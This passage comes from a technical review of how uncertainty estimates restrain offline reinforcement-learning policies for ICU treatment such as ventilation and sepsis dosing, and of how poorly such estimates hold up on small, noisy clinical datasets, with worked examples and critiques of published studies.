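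The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. Only 1% of the patients in the example received dose C, so the intervals could miss every one of them and still cover 90% overall. Calibrating only on patients who received dose C would avoid this, but step 3 would then require the sixth-smallest of five scores, which does not exist. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine patients. With five, the method can only return an interval that covers every possible outcome.

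## How uncertainty estimates are used to restrain clinical policies

An uncertainty estimate has no effect on treatment until some rule acts on it. The rule can subtract it from the estimated value, forbid the treatment, or return the decision to a clinician. The argument for such rules has four premises:

1. The uncertainty estimate is large wherever the estimated value is badly wrong.
2. The penalty or refusal that it triggers is strong enough to change the decision.
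3. The fallback, meaning whatever happens instead, is safe.
4. The remaining error comes from lack of data.

If all four hold, the policy departs from usual treatment only where the records support the change. Dose C shows how each can fail separately. The bootstrap gives zero uncertainty for C because all five patients survived. The Beta(½,½) prior gives a large uncertainty, but C still ranks first after one standard deviation is subtracted. A fallback to plain Q-learning would select C anyway. And if clinicians reserved C for patients who looked stronger, more records would lower the reported uncertainty but leave the estimate misleading.

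The clinical studies below mostly show whether the penalties are strong enough and the fallbacks are safe. Later evidence about small datasets and factors missing from patients' charts tests the assumptions about where the uncertainty estimate is large and where the error comes from.

### Lowering the learning target

The most direct method puts the uncertainty into the Q-learning update. SAC-N uses the lowest of its networks' estimates for the next action:

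target = r + γ · minₖ Qₖ(s′, a′)

Suppose five networks estimate the value of dose C as 1.00, 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The target uses the minimum, 0.40, so the estimate of 1.00, which is high by chance, no longer spreads to earlier states. If all five networks have fitted the data from the five survivors exactly, the minimum is 1.00 and the target is not lowered.

Adding networks strengthens the penalty, but slowly. For normally distributed estimates, going from 20 networks to 500 moves the minimum only from 1.9 to about 3 standard deviations below the average. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) gets a larger penalty from the same number of networks by making them disagree. It adds a term to the training loss:

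η · Σ cos( ∇Qᵢ(s, a), ∇Qⱼ(s, a) )

The sum runs over all pairs of networks, ∇Q is the slope of the estimated value as the dose changes, and η is a weight. The cosine is 1 if two slopes point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so minimising the loss pushes the slopes apart.

Suppose two networks both value a recorded dose of 0.10 µg/kg/min at 0.60. If both values rise by 0.20 for every extra 0.10, both networks value a dose of 0.30 at 1.00, and taking the minimum does not lower the target. If one rises and the other falls at that rate, they value it at 1.00 and 0.20, and the target uses 0.20. When the slopes differ like this, the disagreement grows with distance from the recorded doses, at a rate that depends on η as well as on the data. The disagreement may work well as a penalty without measuring how wrong the value is.

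EDAC's extra term seems to help on simulated robots. In the published scores that Upadhyay collected for nine tasks, EDAC averages 92.9, SAC-N 83.5 and CQL 78.3. About 70% of the gap between EDAC and SAC-N comes from a single hopping task, where EDAC scored 101.7 and SAC-N scored 40.8.

Yousuf and colleagues used EDAC to choose ventilator settings. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Swiss ICU database HiRID, and covered 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation in one-hour steps. They rewarded policies for days off the ventilator and for keeping blood gases and vital signs within safe ranges. They adapted IQL and EDAC to choose the ventilation mode and exact settings together, while their CQL policy chose among ranges of settings.

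The researchers estimated each policy's value by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which uses the old records to train a new Q-function for the finished policy. They also trained a model of the recorded state-action pairs and used it to calculate how probable each policy's choices were. In the table, a lower fit means the policy's choices were less like those in the records.

| Policy | Estimated value | Fit to recorded choices |
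|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not given |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Of the three policies, those with higher estimated values differ more from the records. EDAC differs most, even though it explicitly penalizes uncertainty. Yousuf and colleagues warn that FQE can overestimate values when a policy differs a lot from the data, so EDAC's estimate is the least trustworthy. They think clinicians are most likely to accept IQL.

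The CQL policy chooses ranges, so each range was converted to the most common value within it before the policy was scored. The same conversion lowered the IQL policy's fit from −0.38 to −35.99, so most of CQL's apparent distance may come from the conversion. EDAC outputs exact settings and needs no conversion, so its distance reflects its own choices.

EDAC may have drifted partly because the penalty was weak. Yousuf and colleagues kept η at 0.1 to stop the training loss from diverging. The penalty also has no effect on the choice between volume-controlled and pressure-controlled ventilation, since a yes-or-no choice has no slope. The comparison can't show whether these limitations explain the drift, because the three algorithms differ in much more than their treatment of uncertainty. That would require an *ablation*, which repeats an experiment with one component removed, to compare EDAC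 with and without the ensemble penalty.

The penalties from CQL and an ensemble add up, so combining the two is not necessarily the safest choice. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025) note in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that adding an ensemble to an algorithm that is already pessimistic can worsen its offline performance.

### Changing the strength of the constraint

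CQL applies the same penalty weight α everywhere. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes it depend on the patient's state:

α(s) = α₀ · exp( β · u(s) )

Here u(s) is the estimated uncertainty, α₀ is the weight when uncertainty is zero, and β sets how fast the weight grows with uncertainty. The method, T-CQL, uses a transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, to process a patient's recent history.

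In the three-dose example, CQL picks the lucky dose C at α₀ = 0.005. If β · u is between about 0.6 and 2.4, the weight rises enough for CQL to pick B, the best dose. Above that range, it picks A, the most common dose. Because the weight grows exponentially with β · u, the choice is sensitive to errors in that value, and doubling it from 1.5 to 3 moves the policy from B to A. The weight also applies to the whole state, so it can't be high for dose C, which has five records, and low for dose A, which has 380.

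T-CQL's u is also a strange measure of epistemic uncertainty. The network calculates one number for each time step in the patient's history, and u is the variance of those numbers. It can therefore be high for a patient whose condition changes quickly, even if the data contain thousands of similar patients, and near zero for a patient who has been stable in a very rare condition.

The training objective makes this worse because it multiplies α(s) by the CQL penalty, which is never negative, and nothing in the objective rewards a correct u. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making u smaller, regardless of the data. The code could prevent this, but the published algorithm has no step that does so.

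The researchers trained T-CQL on data from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, covering 11,585 patients and about 994,000 hours of pressure-controlled ventilation. There were 13,440 possible combinations of five settings. The reward combined survival at 90 days with changes in a severity score and in driving pressure, which is linked to lung injury. The researchers compared the policies using FQE and 98 digital twins, which are simulated patients based on data from Aachen University Hospital. A policy passed on a twin if it kept oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure within set limits.

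| Policy | Estimated value (FQE) | Safety limits met on the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Double Q-learning | excluded | 22.4% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent (CQL) | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

The twin results don't depend on the old records, and they contradict FQE about DeepVent. By FQE, DeepVent is far better than clinicians, but on the twins it met the limits less often than clinicians did. T-CQL did best on both measures. However, it met the limits on 47 of the 98 twins (48.0%) and clinicians on 43 (43.9%), a difference of only four simulated patients. The reported spread of about one percentage point covers repeated training runs, not the choice of patients, and another 98 twins could easily reverse that difference.

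T-CQL's lead over DeepVent is larger, at 13 twins, but T-CQL also adds the patient's history and a term that keeps the values similar when the last time step is missing. The study doesn't report a version with these additions and a fixed α, so it's unknown how much the uncertainty u contributed to the lead.

*UNIQ* adjusts IQL rather than CQL. IQL's expectile τ decides whether a state's value lies near the average of the recorded actions or near the best of them. Upadhyay lowers it where an ensemble of value estimates disagrees:

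τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) · sigmoid( −β · (u(s) − 1) )

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and u(s) is the ensemble's spread after conformal scaling. When u(s) is well above 1, the expectile approaches τ_min and the value moves towards the average of recorded practice. A second penalty subtracts κ times the unscaled spread from the value used in the targets.

Upadhyay tested *UNIQ* only on simulated robots, but its ablations are more informative than those of most clinical studies. The full method averaged 59.4 across four tasks. Fixing the expectile at 0.9 reduced the average to 49.1, and removing the conformal scaling reduced it to 45.2. Upadhyay takes these drops as evidence that adapting to uncertainty works.

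In the same table, however, the method averaged 59.1 with only one ensemble member. A single member has no spread, so u is zero in every state, the expectile is constant and the second penalty vanishes. The method therefore did just as well without any uncertainty signal, and the drop at a fixed 0.9 may only mean that 0.9 was a poor constant. With five members, which should estimate the spread better than three, the average fell to 47.2.

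Each ablation score comes from a single training run, and the scores vary a lot. The table appears to list the same configuration (κ = 0) twice, with scores of 74.7 and 82.5 on one walking task. On one hopping task, the full method scores 59.3 in the ablation but 101.6 in the main results, which average three runs. If the ablation run was one of those three, the other two would have to average about 123, which is higher than any score in the main table. The ablation runs may have been shorter.

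### Penalising distance from the records

Wanjari calls his version of this idea geometric pessimism. It computes a penalty for every recorded step before training begins:

1. Find the ten recorded steps with the most similar state and action, and average their distances.
2. Subtract the 30th percentile of these averages and divide by a measure of their typical spread, which gives a score U.
3. If U is positive, subtract a penalty from the step's reward. The penalty is U times a weight that rises from half a base value to twice that value as U grows.

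The closest 30% of steps keep their full reward, and ordinary IQL then trains on the changed rewards. Because the penalties are computed before training, they add no training time.

The algorithm calculates penalties only for steps in the records, rather than for each treatment the policy considers, so a treatment that nobody gave never receives one. IQL already avoids using the values of such treatments. The penalty lowers the value of unusual recorded steps, some of which are unusual because of the patient. If every treatment in a rare state gets the same penalty, the state's estimated value falls but the ranking of treatments there stays the same.

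Wanjari also proves that subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance gives a lower bound on the true value. But the proof subtracts the distance from the finished Q-value, while the algorithm subtracts penalties from rewards. The proof also assumes that Q-values are accurate to within a small error at every recorded pair, but the Q-value for dose C, which is a recorded pair, is wrong by 0.50.

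The experiment isolates the penalty by comparing IQL with and without it. On the MIMIC-III sepsis data, the penalty moved the policy further from clinicians' doses. The average deviation rose from 0.496 to 0.572 for vasopressors and from 0.020 to 0.046 for fluids. Agreement on extreme treatments, such as no treatment or very high doses of both, fell slightly, from 98.4% to 97.9%.

Wanjari considers the larger deviations an improvement because the average Q-value of the policy's actions, minus that of the clinicians' actions, rose from −0.017 to +0.014. However, these values come from each policy's own Q-function, and the two Q-functions were trained on different rewards. A positive difference shows that the policy's Q-function rates the policy's actions above the clinicians', which is also true of plain Q-learning. The sepsis results include no independent estimate of survival.

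Wanjari could run the policies on robots, where the clearest gain was on a hopping task, from 80.1 to 98.9. Upadhyay's table gives a published score of 97.4 for plain IQL on that dataset, so much of the gain may come from a weak baseline. On the two other tasks, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

### Guarding a learned model of the patient

The methods described so far evaluate each step separately, so a series of ordinary treatments can still lead to an unusual state. A litre of IV fluid in one 4-hour step is common enough in sepsis, but the same dose at every step for 72 hours adds up to 18 litres.

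Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, deal with this by training a policy on a learned model of the patient, which predicts the next state after each treatment. A second component, the guardian, draws a boundary around the recorded combinations of state and treatment. It outputs g(s, a) = 0 inside the boundary and 1 outside. The policy then maximises its expected reward subject to a limit:

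E[ g(s₀, a₀) + γ · g(s₁, a₁) + γ² · g(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ c

The left side is the expected number of unsupported steps, with later steps counting slightly less. If c is 0.1 and γ is close to 1, the limit allows about one unsupported step per ten patients. Two more limits discourage low blood oxygen and low urine output, so a supported treatment can still count as unsafe.

The guardian measures rarity, so it would allow a common treatment whose value depends on a badly estimated later state. The algorithm also checks the limit inside the learned model. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will stay in common states, the guardian will not flag the treatment.

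Yan and colleagues prove that, given enough records, the policy stays within the supported region with high probability. Their sample-size condition looks too easy to meet. For 99% confidence and a margin of 0.01 between the theorem's two coverage levels, it requires only 16 records, no matter how many measurements describe a patient. The published formula probably contains an error, because standard bounds of this kind square the margin instead of the number of records and would require about 23,000 records.

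The experiment is a good test of the guardian because it runs four algorithms with and without it. The data are 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, divided into 4-hour steps, and the reward is the inverse of the SOFA score. Two of the algorithms are CQL and a published variant. The other two, TRPO and CPO, train on the patient model, and of those two only CPO enforces the limits on oxygen and urine output.

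| Algorithm | Agreement with clinicians, without → with guardian | Estimated mortality, without → with guardian |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.9% → 90.9% | 4.9% → 5.5% |
| CQL variant | 82.7% → 82.7% | 4.8% → 5.2% |
| TRPO on the patient model | 0.004% → 57.1% | not available → 2.3% |
| CPO on the patient model | 0.004% → 54.9% | not available → 1.4% |

The algorithms that use the patient model need the guardian, because without it they almost never chose what a clinician chose. For CQL, the guardian brought the policy closer to clinicians' choices but also raised estimated mortality towards the 6.3% estimated for standard care. It may have removed a gain that existed only in the estimates or blocked a real improvement, and we can't tell which from the old records.

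Yan and colleagues emphasise the estimated mortality of 1.4%, which is 78% lower than under standard care. For this to be true, better dosing of fluids and vasopressors would have to prevent nearly four in five deaths, which is about as implausible as the AI Clinician's result. The ablation shows that the guardian keeps policies near the data, but the size of the estimated reduction suggests that large errors remain inside the boundary.

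### Acting only when confident

A system can train a policy as usual and then rule out some of its choices, instead of lowering value estimates during training. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) does this with ConformalDQN. One part of the system estimates Q-values by double Q-learning, and another estimates P(a|s), the probability that a clinician would choose each ventilator setting. Conformal calibration on held-out patients gives a minimum probability, and the policy picks the setting with the highest Q-value among those that reach it.

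Suppose the three-dose state is the whole dataset and the desired coverage is 85%, the level Eghbali and colleagues used. Dose A covers 76% of clinicians' choices, and A and B together cover 99%. The minimum probability is therefore 0.23, which allows both A and B, and the policy picks B.

In ConformalDQN, 85% coverage means that the permitted set contains the clinician's setting for at least 85% of recorded steps on average. It does not guarantee anything about survival. A higher "confidence level" adds more settings to the permitted set, which makes the policy less cautious. Above 99% coverage, the set includes dose C, and the policy gives it to everyone. In effect, ConformalDQN keeps the policy close to recorded practice, much like BCQ, and uses conformal prediction to choose the threshold.

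ConformalDQN applies its filter only after training, whereas BCQ also restricts the maximum in the learning target. This difference matters for safety because, in ConformalDQN, an inflated value can still spread to earlier states during training and change the ranking of permitted settings there.

The other difference is that ConformalDQN needs a fallback. BCQ's threshold is relative to the probability of the most common action, so at least one action always passes, but ConformalDQN's threshold is absolute, and sometimes no setting reaches it. For example, if the minimum is 5% and clinicians' choices are spread evenly over 30 settings, each has a probability of 3.3% and none passes. The policy then picks the setting with the highest Q-value among all 343, including any that no clinician used. This amounts to unrestricted Q-learning in the states where clinicians' choices are hardest to predict,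 which contradicts the premise that the fallback is safe. Choosing the most probable setting instead would be an easy fix.

Eghbali and colleagues trained the system on MIMIC-IV, setting aside 2,927 of the 29,270 ventilated patients for calibration. FQE estimated a value of 0.639 for ConformalDQN, 0.581 for CQL and 0.491 for physicians. They translated these values into 90-day survival rates of 83.9%, 81.7% and 74.9%. They also tested the methods on patients with at least one extreme measurement at the start of ventilation. Average Q-values for ConformalDQN and CQL stayed below 1, the highest possible return without intermediate rewards, while those for double Q-learning exceeded it.

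The FQE results omit double Q-learning without the filter, which is the closest to an ablation. It does appear in a comparison of how Q-values correlate with mortality, where the correlation is −0.56 for ConformalDQN, −0.43 for CQL and −0.41 for a plain Q-network. That comparison tests how well a model predicts which patients will die, which it can do without identifying the settings that would save them. The results also lack a behaviour clone, the natural comparison for a filter based on imitation.

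A system can also fall back on a clone deliberately. Neggatu and colleagues train an ensemble of Q-networks and a behaviour clone separately and switch between them when choosing each action. They first reduce the estimated value of the learned policy's action:

Q_reduced = Q_median − f(σ_D) · σ_Q

Here σ_Q is the disagreement among the networks and σ_D is the spread of returns in the dataset, divided by the highest return. The function f(σ_D) = m · (1 − exp(−α/σ_D)) sets the strength of the penalty, where m is the maximum strength and α controls how the strength responds to σ_D. This α is unrelated to the one in CQL. Neggatu and colleagues report that switching can outperform either policy alone on standard benchmarks.

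The dataset term would probably work badly for ICU data. Neggatu and colleagues weaken the penalty when returns vary widely, because they treat a wide spread as a sign that the data contain varied behaviour. In a hospital, returns also vary because some patients are sicker. If survival is scored as +1 and death as −1, σ_D is 0.44 when 95% of patients survive and 0.87 when 75% do. With m and α both set to 1, f falls from 0.90 to 0.68, so the policy would have more freedom in the sicker group even if every patient in both groups had received identical treatment.

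Returning the decision to a clinician is safer than using a clone, since the clinician can examine the patient. The system can do this without making a recommendation, or it can offer several options. For example, it could show every dose whose upper confidence bound is above the highest lower bound. In the three-dose example, returns run from −1 for death to +1 for survival. With the uniform prior and one standard deviation either side, the value ranges are 0.56 to 0.64 for A, 0.57 to 0.71 for B and 0.47 to 0.96 for C. All three doses qualify, which summarizes the data fairly but doesn't help the clinician choose.

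Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, designed a system for sepsis treatment. It uses a physiological model to estimate hidden aspects of the patient's circulation and chooses each hour among nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors. An ensemble trained on bootstrap samples estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and distributional reinforcement learning estimates the spread of outcomes. The system's recommendations combine the action values, the uncertainty and an estimate of what clinicians would do, and depend on how much weight the user gives each.

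A further experiment tested whether requiring agreement among the ensemble's members would restrain the policy. Its voting agents give vasopressors only if at least a set percentage of the members recommend them. For patients who later died, the policies recommended vasopressors more and more often as death approached, while clinicians had given them about 40% of the time on average and much less in the last ten hours. The voting agents, a different distributional algorithm and a weighted average of the ensemble all gave similar results. This comes close to an ablation of the uncertainty rule, which made little difference to this decision.

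As an explanation, Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that families and physicians often decide to stop intensive treatment, and that the training data didn't record those decisions. If so, every member of the ensemble learned from records with the same gap, so their agreement isn't evidence that the advice is right. More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

In the examples shown, uncertainty was low for a patient who survived and rose as a dying patient deteriorated. The estimated values of different treatments were also close together when patients were stable and far apart when they were critically ill. A rule that defers to clinicians when uncertainty is high would therefore give advice mostly when the choice of treatment matters little, and withhold it when the choice matters most. Deferring in these cases may be right, but it makes the system look safer than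 its underlying policy. A study of deferral should report how often the system defers, for which patients, and how good the remaining advice is.

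## How reliable the uncertainty estimates are on small, noisy ICU datasets

An uncertainty penalty can protect patients only if the uncertainty is large wherever the estimated value is badly wrong, and the penalty is then strong enough to change the decision. Researchers have tested these two conditions in several ways, and an estimate that passes one test can fail another.

### Four tests of an uncertainty estimate

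- *Interval calibration* checks how often the stated intervals contain the true value. If a method gives 90% intervals for many Q-values, about 90% of them should contain the true Q-value. Of the four tests, only this one shows whether the uncertainty is the right size.
- *Correlation with error* checks whether the most uncertain estimates are also the most wrong. A method can pass even if all its intervals are far too narrow.
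- *Detection of left-out groups* checks whether uncertainty is higher for a kind of patient that the researchers removed from the training data. It shows whether the method notices unfamiliar patients, but not whether its estimates for them are wrong.
- *Stability across random seeds* checks whether the results stay the same when researchers repeat the training with a different seed, the number that fixes its random choices. A method can be stable and wrong.

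The first two tests require the true Q-value, which nobody knows for a treatment that few patients received. A Q-value is an average over many patients under a policy that no hospital has used, but a patient's chart records only one outcome under one course of treatment. Researchers therefore need either a proxy for the true value or a simulator in which they can run the policy repeatedly.

One proxy is to hide data on a common treatment. In the three-dose example, 380 patients received dose A, so its mean return of 0.60 is fairly precise. A researcher could keep only five of these patients, compute a 90% interval from them, and check whether it contains 0.60. Repeating this with other groups of five gives the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain 0.60. The table shows the expected coverage of two methods. The bootstrap interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard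 deviations.

| True survival rate | Coverage of 90% bootstrap intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61% | 94% |
| 95% | 23% | 77% |

The bootstrap does badly mainly because its interval has no width when all five patients survive. The uniform prior does well at 80% survival but not at 95%, where a single death among the five patients puts the whole interval below the true rate. So a method can pass the test on one group of patients and fail it on a healthier group. The proxy also covers only common treatments, and clinicians may give rare ones to a different kind of patient.

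A second proxy, from *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), checks whether predictions match their learning targets on average within groups of states that have similar predicted values. Researchers can estimate any mismatch from records alone and then correct the predictions.

*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a correction of this kind on simulated robots, where the true values are known. The correction reduced the error in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and policy. The average error fell by 81% where the effective sample size was high, meaning that many records resembled what the policy would do, but rose by 17% where it was low. For one estimator, the calibration error fell while the actual error more than doubled, from 0.465 to 1.03. This proxy is therefore least reliable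 for policies that depart from the records, which most need checking.

### How few outcomes the records hold

Liu and colleagues used a MIMIC-III sepsis cohort with 21,189 ICU stays and 335,703 four-hour steps. They sorted the patients' conditions into 200 states and the treatments into 30 actions, which makes 6,000 state-action pairs with an average of 56 steps each. Pairs with rare doses have far fewer, because clinicians most often gave no vasopressor.

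Even 56 overstates the evidence. When the reward comes only at the end of a stay, each stay provides one outcome, so the dataset holds 21,189 outcomes, not 335,703. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) describes a similar MIMIC-III cohort in which 13% of patients died in hospital. At that rate, Liu and colleagues' data would contain about 2,800 deaths, fewer than one for every two state-action pairs.

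Steps from the same stay also share an outcome. If 56 steps come from 56 patients with an average survival rate of 87%, the standard error of the mean return is 0.09. If they come from only 20 patients, it is 0.15.

Shorter time steps add data points but not patient outcomes. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compares steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, because 4-hour steps may distort how patients' conditions change. Dividing Liu and colleagues' data into 1-hour steps instead of 4-hour steps would give about 1.3 million steps but still only 21,189 outcomes. An uncertainty penalty of c/√n, where n is the number of steps, would halve even though the data included no more patients.

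Treatment effects are small compared with this noise. Suppose 80% of patients survive on one dose and 82.5% on another, roughly the difference between doses A and B. A trial with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level would need about 3,800 patients on each dose to detect that difference. With 56 patients on each, the difference would have to be about 24 percentage points, such as 80% survival against 56%.

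This makes one of Liu and colleagues' results look overconfident. They estimated Q-values on bootstrap samples and rejected every action whose value was significantly lower than that of the recommended action. By this rule, 69.9% of clinicians' recorded decisions were suboptimal "with 99% confidence".

The problem may lie in the significance test. Liu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two lists of numbers and rates the same difference as more significant when the lists are longer. If the lists were the bootstrap estimates, as the description suggests, the significance depends partly on how many times the researchers resampled, not only on how many patients they had. Doses A and B differ in mean return by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.08, so chance could easily explain the difference. But with 100 resamples for each dose, the test would typically put the probability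 of so large a difference arising by chance below one in a million.

### What noisy charts do to ensemble disagreement

An ensemble can reveal an error only if the error differs between its networks. The networks usually train on the same prepared dataset, or on resamples of it, so a mistake in preparing the data affects all of them.

*Imputation*, which fills in missing measurements, is one source of such mistakes. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, explain that it can work if values are missing by chance or for reasons that the other data capture, but fails if the reasons are unrecorded.

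Suppose clinicians did not measure lactate in 1,000 patients, and the researchers filled in the average. 800 of them are fairly well and have a 95% chance of survival, while 200 are very ill and have a 50% chance. If nothing else in the chart separates the two groups, every network learns a survival rate of 86% for all of them, or a value of 0.72 if survival scores +1 and death scores −1. The networks agree closely, but the true value for the very ill patients is 0. Data from more such patients would make the networks agree even more closely without correcting this error.

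*Multiple imputation* can reveal some of this uncertainty by drawing several plausible values for each missing measurement, so that each network can train on a different completed dataset. This helps only if the imputed values are right on average. If clinicians skip the lactate test in patients who look well, the measured values come from sicker patients, and the imputed values will be too high for every network.

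Charting delays can weaken or reverse an apparent treatment effect. If a nurse starts a vasopressor at 3:50 and charts it at 4:10, the drug can appear in the data one time step after it began to work. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg, clinicians give it in half of all steps, and delays cause 20% of treated steps and 20% of untreated steps to be mislabelled. Then the patient actually received the drug in 80% of the steps labelled as treated and 20% of those labelled as untreated, so the data show a rise of only 6 mmHg. Every network trained on these data learns the 6 mmHg effect, and with enough data the 90% interval around it excludes the true value of 10 mmHg.

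Irregular measurement can cause both false agreement and false alarms. When researchers carry the last value forward, a patient who has had no new reading for six hours looks stable in every network's input. Chen and colleagues note that a model can also take as input whether each value was measured, which often helps predict the outcome. But in a hospital that tests everyone more often, an ordinary patient could look unlike the training data, and the networks could disagree for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

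Errors that vary randomly from record to record mostly increase disagreement between the networks, because networks trained on different resamples fit different noise. Chenreddy and Delage warn that ensembles often mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. High disagreement can therefore come from noisy measurements as well as from having few patients. The networks can also agree because they share a mistake.

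### Uncertainty that falls with more visits

Festor and colleagues first tried their method on simple grids, where an agent moves from square to square. In one grid, they kept only about 1% of the recorded moves from the central square, and the method correctly gave that square high epistemic uncertainty.

Their sepsis model also gave high uncertainty only to less visited states, but it is unclear which visits they counted. The text refers to visits in the patient records, but the graph's caption refers to visits in simulated runs of the learned policy. If the caption is right, the graph doesn't directly show how uncertainty depends on the amount of patient data.

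Even if the text is right, the result doesn't establish calibration, because it compares the uncertainty estimates with visit counts rather than with actual errors. Suppose individual returns have a standard deviation of 0.8. The true standard error of a state's estimated value is then 0.25 after 10 visits, 0.08 after 100 and 0.025 after 1,000. A method whose estimates were one tenth of these would show the same downward trend, but its 90% intervals would contain the true value only 13% of the time. Festor and colleagues could have measured how often their intervals contained the true value on the grids, where true values can be computed, but they report no such test.

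The size of the uncertainty matters for the second premise, because a penalty that is ten times too small will rarely change a decision. Multiplying the penalty by ten would correct it in this example, but visit counts alone are not enough to find the right multiplier.

### Lower bounds that turn out too high

The way an ensemble computes its learning targets can also make its uncertainty misleading. In SAC-N and EDAC, all the networks train towards a shared target based on their lowest estimate. Other methods base the shared target on the average minus one standard deviation. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that such shared targets can produce a "pessimistic" value higher than the unpenalised value.

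Penalising uncertain doses can still leave a dose's value above its unpenalised estimate because of the way networks generalise. Suppose the penalty lowers the target for a low dose by 0.50. In a network that fits something close to a straight line, this can raise the value at a high dose, here by 0.25. If the high dose's own penalty is only 0.10, its value ends up 0.15 above the unpenalised estimate.

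With independent targets, each network uses its own estimate of the next action's value, and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only at the end. Uncertainty about the low dose then makes the networks disagree more about the high dose. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.10² + 0.25²) = 0.27, and subtracting it can only lower the value.

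Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the difference for a fixed policy and infinitely wide networks. They also simulated 1,000 small datasets, each with 25 random steps and 60 numbers describing each state and action. In 221 of them, shared targets raised at least one value that they should have lowered. Because the data were artificial, this shows that the fault can easily occur, but not how often it occurs in ICU data.

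The researchers compared shared and independent targets on simulated robots, using programs that differed in only two lines. The shared targets were based on either the minimum of the networks' estimates or their average minus one standard deviation. In maze tasks, both kinds of shared target failed completely, while independent targets beat the best earlier results. In simpler walking tasks with four networks, the average-based targets did worse than a single network, and the minimum-based targets did as well as independent ones. With 64 networks, the minimum-based targets did much worse than independent ones on 7 of 12 datasets. EDAC's good scores on the walking tasks show that a shared minimum can still work as a penalty.

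Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three ensemble designs that share weights between members to save memory or computation. One gives each member its own short vectors, as Nguyen and colleagues' rank-one method does. In the mazes, these ensembles failed with most settings, while ensembles of separate networks worked much more reliably.

### Unfamiliar patients

Ulmer and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates can identify unfamiliar ICU patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay, using 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. The uncertainty methods included Monte Carlo dropout, several kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight. Most of the models predicted deaths well. When shown one patient who died and one who survived, they gave the higher risk to the one who died about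 85% of the time.

The researchers then grouped patients by age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission or diagnosis, and removed one group at a time from the training data. In MIMIC-III, only newborns stood out by their uncertainty. The methods did not reliably identify any other group, and neither did two simple models of how common each patient's measurements are.

Failure on this test isn't always harmful. Many of the left-out patients had measurements similar to those of other patients, and a model can be accurate for a group missing from its training data, as when models trained on either database predicted deaths well in the other. Emergency admissions are more worrying. The models ranked a pair of these patients correctly only 71–74% of the time, but the uncertainty estimates barely distinguished them from familiar patients. This contradicts the premise that uncertainty is large where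 estimates are badly wrong.

In another test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen input by between 10 and 10,000, as a recording error might. For most methods, the uncertainty fell as the values became more extreme. This can happen because a predicted probability can't exceed 100%. Suppose two networks predict death risks of 57% and 67% from a standardised heart rate of 1. At 10, they could predict 95% and 99.9%, and at 100 both would predict practically 100%, so their disagreement would disappear.

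Q-networks usually have no such upper limit. If their estimates grow in proportion to the input, the disagreement between networks grows too, so the result for corrupted values may not apply to treatment policies. The result for left-out groups is harder to dismiss, because many of those patients had fairly ordinary measurements.

Anchored ensembles, which pull each network towards its own random set of weights, did better on parts of the test. They were among the few methods whose uncertainty rose with the size of the corruption. They work much like random prior functions, and Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchors keep the networks different from one another. Anchored ensembles trained on MIMIC-III also flagged eICU patients as unlike their training data, but those trained on eICU did not flag MIMIC-III patients. A hospital could not know in advance which result would apply to its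 own data.

### Networks that disagree about the same patient

Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, trained 200 networks on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital, changing only the random seed. The networks ranked pairs of patients correctly 86.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between networks. For some patients, however, the predicted risks differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

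The researchers then set each network's threshold to detect 70% of deaths. For some patients, some networks still predicted death and others survival. A hospital that trained only one network would see a single risk estimate for each patient and a good overall score, with no sign that training with another random seed could have reversed a patient's prediction.

The predicted risks were also well calibrated on average, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% died. That doesn't mean the uncertainty about those risks was well calibrated. The study shows that the predictions are unstable, but it can't show whether the spread between networks matches their error, because nobody can observe an individual patient's true risk.

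Disagreement and mortality both rose with age. Part of the rise in disagreement may come from the probability scale rather than from a shortage of older patients. A change in a network's internal score that raises a 5% risk to 8% would raise a 50% risk to 62%. A rule that returns uncertain cases to clinicians could therefore mostly select the sickest patients, whether or not data on them are scarce.

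The networks that were more accurate for men tended to be less accurate for women, with a correlation of −0.44. Choosing a network by its overall score could therefore favour one sex by accident.

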